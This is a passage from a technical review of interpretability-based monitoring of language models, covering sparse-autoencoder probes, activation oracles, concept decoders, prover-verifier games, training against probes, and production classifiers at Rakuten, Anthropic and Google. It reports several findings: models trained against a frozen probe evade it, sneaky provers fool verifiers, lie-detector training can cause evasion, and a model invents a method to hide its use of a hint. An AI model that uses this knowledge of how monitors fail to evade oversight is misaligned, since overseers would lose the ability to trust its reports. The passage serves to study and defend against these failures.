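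Features have been more helpful for inspecting training data. Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to recognise harmful requests about biological weapons. One feature that strongly predicted "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headers. It was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, and most of the prompts where it was active were harmless. The correlation held in these datasets, but formatting instructions don't make a request harmless.

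Removing the feature and retraining the classifier lowered performance on the datasets that shared the pattern but left it about the same on the "human" dataset. The classifier's mistake had therefore raised its scores on test data from the same source as the training data. The bank should be equally wary of a high score on held-out messages from the same period as the training data.

Smith and colleagues found a comparable flaw. A feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating their two sources, because Alpaca contained questions and HarmBench contained only instructions. They removed this and other formatting differences before running the tests described above, so the SAE may have contributed to the dense probe's near-perfect score. Other methods can find such flaws too. Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results by looking at the texts that a dense probe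 responded to most strongly.

For this purpose, the SAE doesn't have to belong to the monitored model. Smith and colleagues point out that the flaw is in the data, so one could use Gemma 2 and its SAEs to find it before training a probe on a larger model. The bank could run its labelled messages through A, list the features that differ most between fraud and other messages, and notice that one responds to gift cards. It could then collect more varied examples and train a dense probe on B's activations. This would work even if A and B represented text in completely different ways.

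A's features could also help to explain alarms. Rahman proposes a two-stage system called InterpGuard, in which a dense probe decides which prompts to flag and the SAE is used only on those prompts. The dense probe reached an AUROC of 95.7% on jailbreak datasets it had not seen. For 98% of harmful prompts, at least one of the ten strongest features had a label related to safety. Such labels are less useful if they also appear often for harmless prompts. If the bank used A's features to explain an alarm from B's probe, the labels would describe how A represented the message, which might not be what triggered B's probe.

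### Predicting another model's mistakes

Some classifier results do favour SAE features. In Anthropic's study, a feature-based classifier had an AUROC of 96% on prompts translated into other languages or encoded in other formats, compared with 90% for one using raw activations. But the SAE's training data included a large share of biology text, and raw activations did slightly better on the "human" dataset.

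Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report a broader advantage on jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic language. They used ready-made SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, 9B and the 9B chat model (9B-IT). For each text, they added up each feature's strength over all tokens and recorded a 1 if the total was above 1 and a 0 otherwise. They then trained a linear classifier on these values.

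They measured success with the F1 score, which combines *precision* $P$, here the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, with *recall* $R$, the share of positive cases that the classifier flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The SAE features achieved a *macro F1* (the average of the F1 scores for each class) above 0.8 and did better than word counts and dense probes. Part of the advantage may come from the features using the whole text, while the dense probes used only the last token. Smith and colleagues note that in Kantamneni's tests, combining features across tokens sometimes beat a dense probe on a single token, but didn't consistently beat dense probes that could also use the whole text.

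Gallifant and colleagues also report that features transfer from the 2B model to the 9B chat model. They did not move a dictionary or a trained classifier between the two. Instead, the experiment had four steps:

1. The 9B chat model answered factual questions, in some cases with a passage that supported the right answer and in others with an altered one.
2. GPT-4o-mini marked each answer as correct or incorrect.
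3. The 2B model read the same questions, and its own SAE turned its activations into features.
4. A new linear classifier learned to predict from these features whether the 9B model's answer had been correct.

This is close to the bank's arrangement, with the 2B model as A and the 9B chat model as B. B stays fixed, and a small detector learns to predict B's mistakes from A's features. On the original passages, macro F1 was above 0.8, and the 2B model's features predicted the 9B model's mistakes nearly as well as the 9B model's own features did, and sometimes better. Scores fell by about 20% on altered passages.

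The result is encouraging for a bank that can't see inside B, but it probably reflects the questions more than B's computation. The 2B features could only describe the input. If the 9B model's own features were hardly better, most of the predictable mistakes may have come from questions or passages that would mislead any similar model. The two models also share an architecture and a training corpus, as Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge, and the bank's A and B might not. The bank would still have to grade a sample of B's answers to train the detector.

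When trained on English and tested on toxic messages in Spanish, Russian or German, the classifier also scored 15% to 20% lower than classifiers trained on the test language. Gallifant and colleagues leave tests of other changes, such as from news to social media, to future work.

### The effect of the probe's size

The dense probes above were linear, so a larger probe might have extracted more from the activations. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Linear Probes* on four fixed models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Their probes used the average activation $h$ over a prompt to classify the prompt as harmful or harmless. The prompts came from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset with 86,800 training and 1,700 test examples, many of them written to mislead classifiers.

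Their main proposal adds higher powers to a linear probe:

$$s(h) = b + w \cdot h + \sum_{k=2}^{5}\sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r} \cdot h)^k$$

Each added term measures the activation along a learned direction $u_{k,r}$ and raises the result to the power $k$, which lets the probe respond to combinations of entries as well as to each entry separately. For an activation of length $D$, the linear probe has $D + 1$ parameters. Each of the four higher powers adds $64(D + 1)$, so the full probe is 257 times as large. For Gemma 3 27B, it has about 1.4 million parameters instead of 5,377. Oldfield and colleagues also trained ordinary neural networks with one hidden layer and about the same number of parameters.

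The F1 scores in the table are percentages. The validation examples were chosen at random from the training collection, and the test examples are a separate set.

| Monitored model | Linear, validation | Polynomial, validation | Linear, test | Polynomial, test | Neural network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.83 | 98.34 | 88.03 | 88.86 | 88.49 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.77 | 97.62 | 85.53 | 85.57 | 85.48 |
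| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.37 | 98.13 | 86.70 | 88.05 | 87.86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.10 | 97.18 | 83.24 | 84.48 | 83.77 |

Making the probe 257 times larger improved the test score by at most 1.35 points, while every probe in the table scored more than 9 points lower on test data than on validation data. Some of this drop could come from a different share of harmful prompts, which affects F1, but the change in data clearly mattered more than the size of the probe. On Qwen3, the polynomial gained almost two points on validation data and nearly nothing on the test set, so the extra capacity had mostly fit patterns specific to the training collection. Gains were larger than average for particular categories of harmful prompt, where the polynomial improved accuracy by up to 10%.

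These small gains suggest that, by the middle layers, a weighted sum of the monitored model's activations can already separate harmful from harmless prompts, so a larger probe has little to add. This also helps to explain why features from the same model add so little. In the parity example, the supplied feature was valuable because a linear predictor couldn't compute it from the raw bits. Here, a linear probe can already read the relevant property from the activation, and the features are computed from that same activation, with some information lost.

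If the bank can read B's activations, A's dictionary would therefore have to outperform a dense linear probe on them. If the bank can read only the text, A could help a small detector much more, because the detector can't do a language model's processing itself. But running the text through A also produces A's raw activations, and most of these tests suggest that the detector would do at least as well with those as with the dictionary's features.

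## Experiments with joint training

In most of the experiments above, researchers finished the features before training a detector on them, and they kept the monitored model fixed. "Joint training" can mean training the system that reads the activations, sometimes along with the features, while leaving the monitored model alone. It can also mean training the monitored model, using the features as a training signal. The bank could train a reader without changing B. B's provider might train B before delivering the next version, which would affect the bank too.

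### Training a model to read activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. Each oracle is a copy of the model it reads, with a small set of added weights that training adjusts. The question arrives as ordinary text with some placeholder tokens in front. At each placeholder, the oracle's own activation $h$ in an early layer is combined with an activation $v$ from the monitored model:

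$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The rescaling gives every supplied vector the same relative strength, so the oracle can also accept activations from different layers or the difference between two activations.

The four monitored models were Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Training used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes/no questions from seven classification datasets, and a prediction task in which the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it received. The prediction task needs no labels. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for the Llama model.

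The main tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret. Each of 20 versions of Gemma, for example, hinted at a secret word but never said it. The oracle was trained only on activations from the original Gemma, yet it named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On versions of Llama that followed hidden encoded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind on three of four auditing tasks.

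An oracle might do well just by recovering the input text from the activations. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, then gave them prompts containing only a name, so that the answer was in the model's weights but not in the prompt. Oracles for the three open models named the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so the oracles missed most of what the models could report.

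An oracle trained on one version of a model could read fine-tuned versions without further training, which is encouraging for the bank. But the tests used narrow changes to the model, and a provider's update would probably change much more. The oracles also often give wrong answers and are not trained to express uncertainty, which makes it hard to set an alarm threshold. In an informal test on hallucinations, simply prompting a model also worked well.

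### Training the features and their reader together

An activation oracle gives an answer without showing what it relied on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, add a narrow bottleneck that people can inspect. Their work comes from the research organisation Transluce. An encoder turns each activation $a$ of a fixed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into strengths for 32,768 concepts, keeps the 16 strongest, and converts them back into a vector:

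$$a' = W_{emb}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc})$$

The encoder has nearly the same form as a top-k SAE, but it has to supply a second language model, the decoder, with useful information rather than reconstruct the activation. The decoder is a copy of the monitored Llama with added trainable weights. It receives only the 16 concepts per token, and the encoder is never given the question the decoder must answer.

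Training has two stages:

1. The monitored model reads 32 tokens of web text. The encoder processes its activations on the last 16 of these, and the decoder has to predict the 16 tokens that follow. The encoder and decoder learn together.
2. The encoder is now frozen. The decoder learns to answer questions about what the monitored model assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married. It trains on 78 such attributes, and the test uses two others, gender and age.

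Huang and colleagues also tried replacing the encoder with an SAE that had already been trained on the same text. The decoder did poorly, even though it went through both stages of training with the SAE's features. With the jointly trained encoder and at least 36 million tokens of training, the decoder was about as accurate as one that received the full activations.

When Huang and colleagues added a known concept to the activations, the 16 best-matching SAE features were more often directly relevant to it than those of the jointly trained encoder. One likely reason is that an SAE favours directions that vary a lot, while joint training favours directions that help to predict later text. The features most informative to a person may therefore not be the ones that a particular reader model can use best.

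The encoder and decoder could also develop a private code. To check for this, a separate model used an automatically generated description of each concept to predict where it would be active. In short training runs, the jointly trained concepts scored better than SAE features on this test. In longer runs their scores levelled off, and SAEs with 50 active features overtook them. The concepts were fairly easy to describe, but a description of when a concept is active may not show how the decoder uses it. For one male user, the relevant concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The decoder could use these to infer that the user was male, although neither description mentions gender.

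The inspectable concepts did help to check some of the decoder's claims. Llama often states that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked what non-numerical ideas Llama was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the strongest in over 90% of cases. Meng and colleagues had already found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects this error, which gives the explanation causal support. The decoder also attributed about half of Llama's refusals to legal liability, but the evidence for this is weaker. A concept for legal or formal contexts was active in 48 of 50 cases, but its description also includes full stops, and no experiment showed that it caused the refusals.

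In another test, Huang and colleagues asked Llama for very large prime numbers and put the answer in the prompt as a secret hint. This resembles the case in which B confirms a payment because of the customer's message rather than the account record. When asked afterwards how it found the answer, Llama tended to invent a clever method. Decoders that read its activations revealed the hint much more often, and the best of them had no bottleneck. Removing the bottleneck also more than tripled the rate at which the decoder named the harmful request in one of three kinds of jailbreak. A narrow bottleneck makes the decoder's answers easier to audit, but it can remove information the decoder needs to answer correctly.

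### Whether a model explains itself better than another model does

Oracles and concept decoders both start from a copy of the monitored model. The bank wants to know whether a reader built from A could read B as well as one built from B. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by training several explainers for one fixed target, Llama-3.1-8B. The explainers learned to describe SAE features of the target, using published descriptions as the correct answers. If an explainer's activations differed in length from the target's, a linear map for each layer converted one to the other.

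The table gives scores out of 100. For SAE features not used in training, a language model judged how closely the explainer's description matched the published one. For the other two columns, the score is the correlation between a direction's real activity and the activity a simulator predicted from the description.

| Explainer | SAE features | Full activations | Differences between activations |
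|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map starts at random | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map fitted in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have *privileged access* to their own internals. The 70-billion-parameter model explained the target less well than the target explained itself, although the larger model is far more capable. However, Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative of the target, did as well as the target, so the explainer doesn't have to be the same model. Fitting the linear map in advance also made up much of the larger model's shortfall. Both results suggest that a good part of the advantage comes from having activations in a similar format.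 The same problem of translating between formats arises when probes are moved between models.

An explainer built from A might therefore describe B's SAE features reasonably well. It would be much less reliable on B's full activations, where every explainer not built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did worse than looking up the most similar labelled feature. It would also need more labels. With 1,024 training features per layer (0.8% of the total), the target reached 71% to 89% of its final scores when explaining itself, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own final scores, which were lower.

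In two further tests, explainers predicted what the target, Qwen3-8B, would do after an intervention. When the intervention replaced one of the target's activations, an explainer trained from Qwen gave exactly the right answer in 64.0% of cases, and one trained from Llama-3.1-8B did so in 54.1%. When the intervention removed a hint from a multiple-choice question, the figures were 83.4% and 58.1%.

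Translation can't account for the gap in the hint test, because both explainers received only text. A simpler explanation is that a copy of Qwen can answer the question itself and will usually give the same answer as Qwen. This helps predict Qwen's behaviour, but it isn't evidence of insight into Qwen's internals. If the bank has a copy of B's weights, it could train that copy as an explainer without changing the B that serves customers.

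### What a small checker can make readable

Some artefacts are written explanations that people also need to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) tested whether training a strong model to satisfy a smaller one also makes the strong model's writing easier for people to judge. The work predates the readers described above and doesn't involve activations, but it tested how the reader's size affects the result.

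The *prover* and the smaller *verifier* were both from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the problems were grade-school mathematics with known answers. Each round of training had two steps:

1. The verifier started from its original weights and learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the initial prover and from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned to write solutions in two roles. In the helpful role it received a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.

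The roles correspond to Merlin and Morgana, except that here the prover can write anything. Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge each solution.

When the prover trained only to get answers right, its solutions became harder for the contractors to judge. When it trained against a verifier with a thousandth of its computing power, the contractors judged its helpful solutions more accurately and quickly over the rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the initial model's, and more of them were correct. Sneaky solutions became harder to catch, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

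Training went similarly with verifiers between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's size. With a verifier 1/10,000 of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions were weak and hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but also hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work at all and that the prover can easily anticipate a very large one's mistakes. This resembles the example with two parity features, in which only the mid-sized network benefited from them.

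Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that a prover trained to write readable solutions reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for one trained only for correctness. This drop in accuracy is the *legibility tax*. They avoid it by splitting the work between two models. A *solver* trains only for correctness and is then frozen, and a separate *translator* learns to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier can check them. The translator has to keep the solver's final answer, and it gets no reward for making the solution convincing if that answer is wrong.

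In their experiment, the solver and translator were based on Llama-2-7B-chat and the verifier on the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%. A prover trained similarly to Kirchner's was right on only 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that part of that gap may be because the prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. They ran no tests with people, so it is unknown whether the translations are easier for a person to check.

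The division of work would suit the bank, because B could stay frozen while a separate translator learned to make B's answers checkable. But the translator would receive only B's output, so it could produce a clear and valid justification unrelated to how B reached the answer.

### Training the monitored model on a probe's score

A provider could also use interpretability results to change the model itself. *Features as Rewards* does this to reduce hallucinations. A probe uses the model's features to estimate whether a claim is true. Reinforcement learning then uses this estimate to reward the model for making fewer false claims and correcting those it has already made. This avoids asking an external judge about each answer, but it relies on the probe being *calibrated*, which means that about 30% of the claims it rates 30% likely to be false are false.

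Whether the probe stays calibrated depends partly on which model's activations it reads. If the model in training writes an answer and the probe reads a frozen model's activations on that answer, training can change the text but not how the frozen model processes it. If the probe reads the activations of the model in training, training can change those too. If A's features were used to train B, A would be frozen, so B could raise its score only through what it wrote.

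*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests the case in which the probe reads the model in training. The probe's score was the only signal for better behaviour. To reduce harmful answers, the experiments used Mistral 7B Instruct, which has little built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals had been removed. To reduce dishonesty, they used Qwen3-14B. For harmful answers, the procedure was as follows:

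1. Fit a probe on activations from 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers in an existing dataset.
2. Let the model answer eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and have the probe score each token of its answers.
3. Change the model's added weights to lower the scores, while keeping its answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original model.
4. Either leave the probe frozen or train it further on the same labelled answers, using activations from the changed model.
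5. Repeat from step 2, for 50 steps in all.

Let $z_k(h_t)$ be the score that probe $k$ gives to token $t$, with positive scores indicating harm. The quantity minimised in step 3 is

$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\ 1 + z_k(h_t)\big) + \beta\,L_{KL}$$

Here $\mathcal T$ is the set of answer tokens and $K$ is the number of probes. With one probe, tokens that score 0.5, −0.4 and −3 contribute 1.5, 0.6 and 0, so a token contributes nothing once its score is −1 or lower. $L_{KL}$ measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary requests have moved from the original ones, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Some runs used 16 probes at once, and a token then contributed nothing only if it scored −1 or lower on every probe.

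Optimising a model against a monitor can weaken the monitor, as happened with frozen probes. The probe part of the loss fell to zero, but harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 for every model and probe type. With continuously updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially and scores on general benchmarks stayed close to their original levels.

The share of honest answers under pressure rose from 47% to 63% with an updated linear probe, and to 75% with a set of linear probes. The honest answers were coherent and often challenged a false premise. For harmful requests, at most 1% of the selected models' responses were explicit refusals. The models more often changed the subject, gave an answer without usable content, or, especially in Mistral's case, produced broken text. One model responded to a request about a bomb with a recipe for chicken fajitas. The loss penalises activations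 associated with harm but doesn't specify what a good response looks like, so a bank would probably need to combine this loss with examples of proper refusals.

Such training can make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector. In *Preference learning with lie detectors can induce honesty or evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector to label pairs of answers, and a model then learned from the preferred ones. According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the outcome in this and related work depends on the quality of the detector, the training algorithm, and the strength of the regularisation, which keeps the model near its starting point.

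Even if a detector never flags an honest answer, the share of lies it catches can determine whether training favours honesty. Suppose a lie earns 1 point more than an honest answer but loses 2 points if the detector flags it. If the detector catches 80% of lies, lying changes the expected reward by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so training favours honesty. If it catches only 40%, the change is 1 − 0.8 = +0.2, so training favours lying.

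A developer may also train against a detector by accident. The Alignment Project, a research fund, wants to support work on this problem and gives the example of a monitor's labels leaking into training. If B's provider trained the next version of B on conversations that the bank's detector had already filtered, that version could adapt to the detector.

### Whether probes still work after training

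The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique" because it could leave developers with no reliable way to inspect the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests this concern by fitting new linear probes after training and measuring their AUROC on 250 unseen examples of each class.

| Model the new probe reads | Mistral 7B, harm | Llama 3 8B, harm | Qwen3-14B, dishonesty |
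|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88% | 89% | 99% |
| After training with one updated linear probe | 87% | 90% | 98% |
| After training with 16 updated non-linear probes | 85% | 87% | 99% |

New probes did equally well after the models were trained against a frozen linear probe, scoring 88% for Mistral and 90% for Llama. The frozen probe had stopped working, but harmful and harmless answers were still separable. The activations for both had shifted relative to the frozen probe's fixed threshold.

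The results are good evidence that short training of this kind doesn't erase the property from the activations, but weaker evidence that an auditor could still catch misbehaviour, because the answers in this test came from existing datasets and not from the trained models. A high AUROC shows that a model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text when it reads it. It doesn't show whether a new probe would catch the model's own remaining failures. In one harmless recipe that a trained model wrote, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The paper takes this as a sign that the concept remains detectable, but the probe may be responding only to the topic, which would give an auditor a false alarm.

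The probes for dishonesty have a similar limit. They scored 98% to 99% on new examples from the dataset they were fitted on, but on the benchmark used to measure honesty, such probes separated honest from dishonest answers poorly even before training.

The training was also brief, with 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for dishonesty, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The attacks used to test the safer models were not adapted to this kind of training, and the paper leaves open whether it is robust under stronger optimisation. The experiments show that monitoring can still work after some training on a model's internals, but they don't establish how much such training a monitor can withstand.

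### Frozen, refitted and co-trained features

A frozen artefact keeps its definition, so its scores will be calculated the same way next year as they are today. That helps the bank only as long as B stays fixed or changes little. Training B under the artefact leaves the definition unchanged but may break its connection to B's behaviour. Refitting restores that connection, and features trained alongside their reader fit that reader better from the start, but both approaches have drawbacks.

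| Features | What they preserve | What they risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Definitions, labels, thresholds and earlier tests, as long as the monitored model is fixed | A poor fit to the reader, and false reassurance if the monitored model trains against them |
| Refitted periodically | The link between the features and a set of labelled examples as the model changes | Errors and gaps in the labels, and thresholds that no longer apply after each refit |
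| Trained alongside their reader | The information this reader needs for its task | Meanings that people misread, and features of little use to another reader |
| Trained alongside the monitored model | A training signal that follows the model's changing activations | No independent check, unless someone keeps a separate monitor out of training |

Refitting a probe depends heavily on the labelled examples. Every refit of the harmfulness probe used the same 1,500 labelled answers. If those answers had lacked some kind of harm, each new probe would probably have missed it. Training the probe from scratch after each step worked about as well as updating it, although harm then became harder to detect in some of the later layers. Kirchner and colleagues found that retraining also helps monitors that read text. Their verifiers became harder to fool when retrained on the prover's newer solutions.

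None of these experiments tested whether features from one model could still monitor a separately built model after that model had been trained with those features as a constraint. The nearest evidence on the reader's side is that the finished SAE failed in the concept decoder, where the features, the reader and the monitored model all came from the same Llama. A dictionary from model A would probably be no easier for a reader of model B to use.

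While B stays fixed, the bank has good reason to keep A's features frozen and train only the small detector that uses them. When the provider delivers a new version of B, the bank should run its labelled messages through that version, compare the old detector with a newly fitted one, and check both on the new version's own answers. It should also ask the provider whether the training used any interpretability features or any of the bank's alarms. Keeping a second set of labelled messages that the provider never receives would give the bank a test that the new version could not have adapted to.

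## Monitors in use and what they cost

Few companies have published details of monitors that read a model's internals on real traffic. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, reads the internals of a second model that runs beside the *served model*, the one that answers its users. Google and Anthropic read the internals of the served model itself. The bank could copy Rakuten's approach without anyone's help, but it would need access to B's activations to copy Google's or Anthropic's.

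### Rakuten's filter for personal data

Rakuten wanted to remove personal data from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a filter built on Llama 3.1 8B, which reads each user message in parallel with the main model and writes nothing itself. Goodfire calls such a second model a *sidecar*. The filter has three steps:

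1. The sidecar reads the message in pieces of up to 128 tokens, which overlap by 32.
2. An SAE turns the sidecar's activations at layer 12 into strengths for 32,768 features.
3. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, labels each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

Goodfire trained the SAE on English and Japanese web text and then froze it, so only the random forest was trained on labelled examples. These examples were synthetic because Rakuten's users had not sent their personal data to be used for training, and Goodfire had no access to real messages. The developers then tested the filter on synthetic messages, on a mixture closer in format to real traffic, and on real messages.

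The SAE filter generalised better from synthetic to real data than probes on raw activations did, an advantage that SAE features have not shown over dense probes in most comparisons. Goodfire suggests that the change in data may have been larger than in earlier studies, and that an SAE with fewer features may generalise better. The task also involved labelling single tokens and reading Japanese, which Llama handles less well. The SAE filter had no advantage on English-only data.

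Goodfire reports an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% for simply prompting the same Llama model to find the personal data. The 96% may not hold for real messages, because Goodfire doesn't say in its text which test set produced it and gives the recall on real messages only in charts.

The filter cost a tenth as much as using GPT-5 Mini as a judge and a five-hundredth as much as using Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. A page for Goodfire's customers gives the lower end of the savings as 15-fold rather than 10-fold. All these figures come from the companies that built and adopted the filter.

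A fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, matched the SAE filter at finding the exact boundaries of personal data and beat it when finding half of an item was enough. Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning is sometimes the better choice. With a sidecar, however, a company can add probes with almost no extra computation and without disturbing the existing ones. The bank's detectors for fraud and for unfamiliar messages could likewise share a single run of model A.

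### Detecting hallucinations in another model's text

Rakuten's filter scans users' messages, but the bank also wants to check B's answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a detector built on one model can find invented names, dates and citations in another model's text. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the training answers using web searches.

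Researchers built detectors on five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each detector combined a linear probe with a small set of weights added to the model. On answers from the other four models, a detector's AUROC was typically within 2 to 4 percentage points of its AUROC on its own model's answers. A detector built on Mistral-Small-24B also did about equally well whether it was trained on that model's answers or on Llama-3.1-8B's.

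Detectors built on larger models did better, but every detector did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that text from a large model may contain correct facts that a smaller model hasn't learned and so can't confirm. If the bank's A is much smaller than B, A may therefore raise false alarms about B's most specialised answers.

Adding weights to the served model can change its answers, so the researchers had to penalise such changes during training. A separate reader avoids this problem because the bank can adapt A without affecting B. But the bank then has to run A on every answer, which takes more compute than reading activations B has already produced.

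The best detectors found about 70% of the invented items in long answers at a false-positive rate of 10%, which Obeso and colleagues consider insufficient for production use. The labels were also imperfect. In a test with planted errors, the labelling procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

### What a second model can and cannot see

A second model can work out what a text is about, whether an answer fits the question, and whether the answer's claims match what the second model has learned. It has no access to what the served model computed but did not write, such as whether the served model confirmed a payment based on the account record or on the customer's claim.

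*Sightline* (2026) tries to estimate which parts of a prompt a closed model used. It runs an open model, the *surrogate*, on the recorded prompt and answer, then examines the surrogate's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the payment example, these weights might show that the surrogate linked the answer to the account record. Because the weights describe the surrogate's computation, *Sightline* has to test separately how well that computation predicts the closed model's.

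*Proxy Confidence* (2026) gives a small open model a closed model's context, available tools and chosen action. It then asks the small model whether the action is correct and uses the probability of the reply as a confidence score. This could reveal mistakes that the closed model states confidently, but if both models share a misconception, the small one will probably be confident too.

A probe on the served model can raise an alarm before the model starts to answer. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) uses the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict whether an agent is about to give in to a request to reveal a secret. A second model could read the same prompt, but it could only estimate what a model like the served one would do.

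The researchers obtained the activations by running saved prompts through a copy of the open-weight model. The bank could do the same if it had a copy of B's weights, but it would have to run B twice. The researchers also trained a simple text classifier on the same labelled examples, to determine how much of the probe's performance came from the activations rather than from its training. The bank should make this comparison before paying for access to B's internals.

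### Probes inside Claude and Gemini

A probe on the served model needs very little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes a few hundred thousand operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, or two per parameter. By the same rule, running an eight-billion-parameter sidecar on all the text would add about 11% to the compute needed to serve a 70-billion-parameter model.

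Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate models to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It read only text, added 23.7% to the computing cost and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The newer system has two stages:

1. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as it writes. It keeps a running average of its scores, so one odd token is less likely to raise an alarm.
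2. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the conversation. The final score gives the probe a weight of 55% and the classifier 45%.

In December 2025, Anthropic tested this system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, running it alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. It used about a fortieth of the computing power of a system that ran a Haiku-sized classifier on every conversation.

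The 0.05% is the share of all queries flagged, including harmful ones, so wrong flags make up at most 0.05% of traffic, but this isn't a measured false-positive rate. It also doesn't measure how many harmful conversations the system missed. In a separate comparison, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, a difference that the average for all traffic could easily hide.

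Anthropic seems to have kept this design. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Anthropic also uses a probe and a second-stage classifier to guard Claude Opus 5 against misuse for cyberattacks. Its *Cyber Verification Program* reduces the harm from false alarms by blocking less for approved security professionals.

Google's probes also monitor for cyberattack misuse, but they run on the user's prompt rather than the model's answer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues developed probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), and their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. The paper reports false-positive rates for test data but not for the live service.

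The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. The bank should expect a similar gap between everyday messages and questions about how to recognise a scam. Kramár and colleagues also tested a two-stage system in which the probe classifies the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. It made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margin of error was wide.

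### Long inputs and new model versions

Most of the Gemini probes were trained on short prompts, and some failed badly on long ones. Kramár and colleagues tested this by placing harmful requests before, after or among large amounts of code. The long prompts with ordinary requests averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Method | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Long attacks missed |
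|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Highest-scoring token for each of 20 learned scores | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe, highest average over 10 tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% |

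Averaging fails on long prompts because the rest of the prompt dilutes the harmful part. Suppose each token of a 100-token harmful request scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the monitor raises an alarm when the average is above 0. The average is 2 in a 200-token prompt but almost exactly −1 in a 900,000-token prompt, so the monitor misses the request in the longer one.

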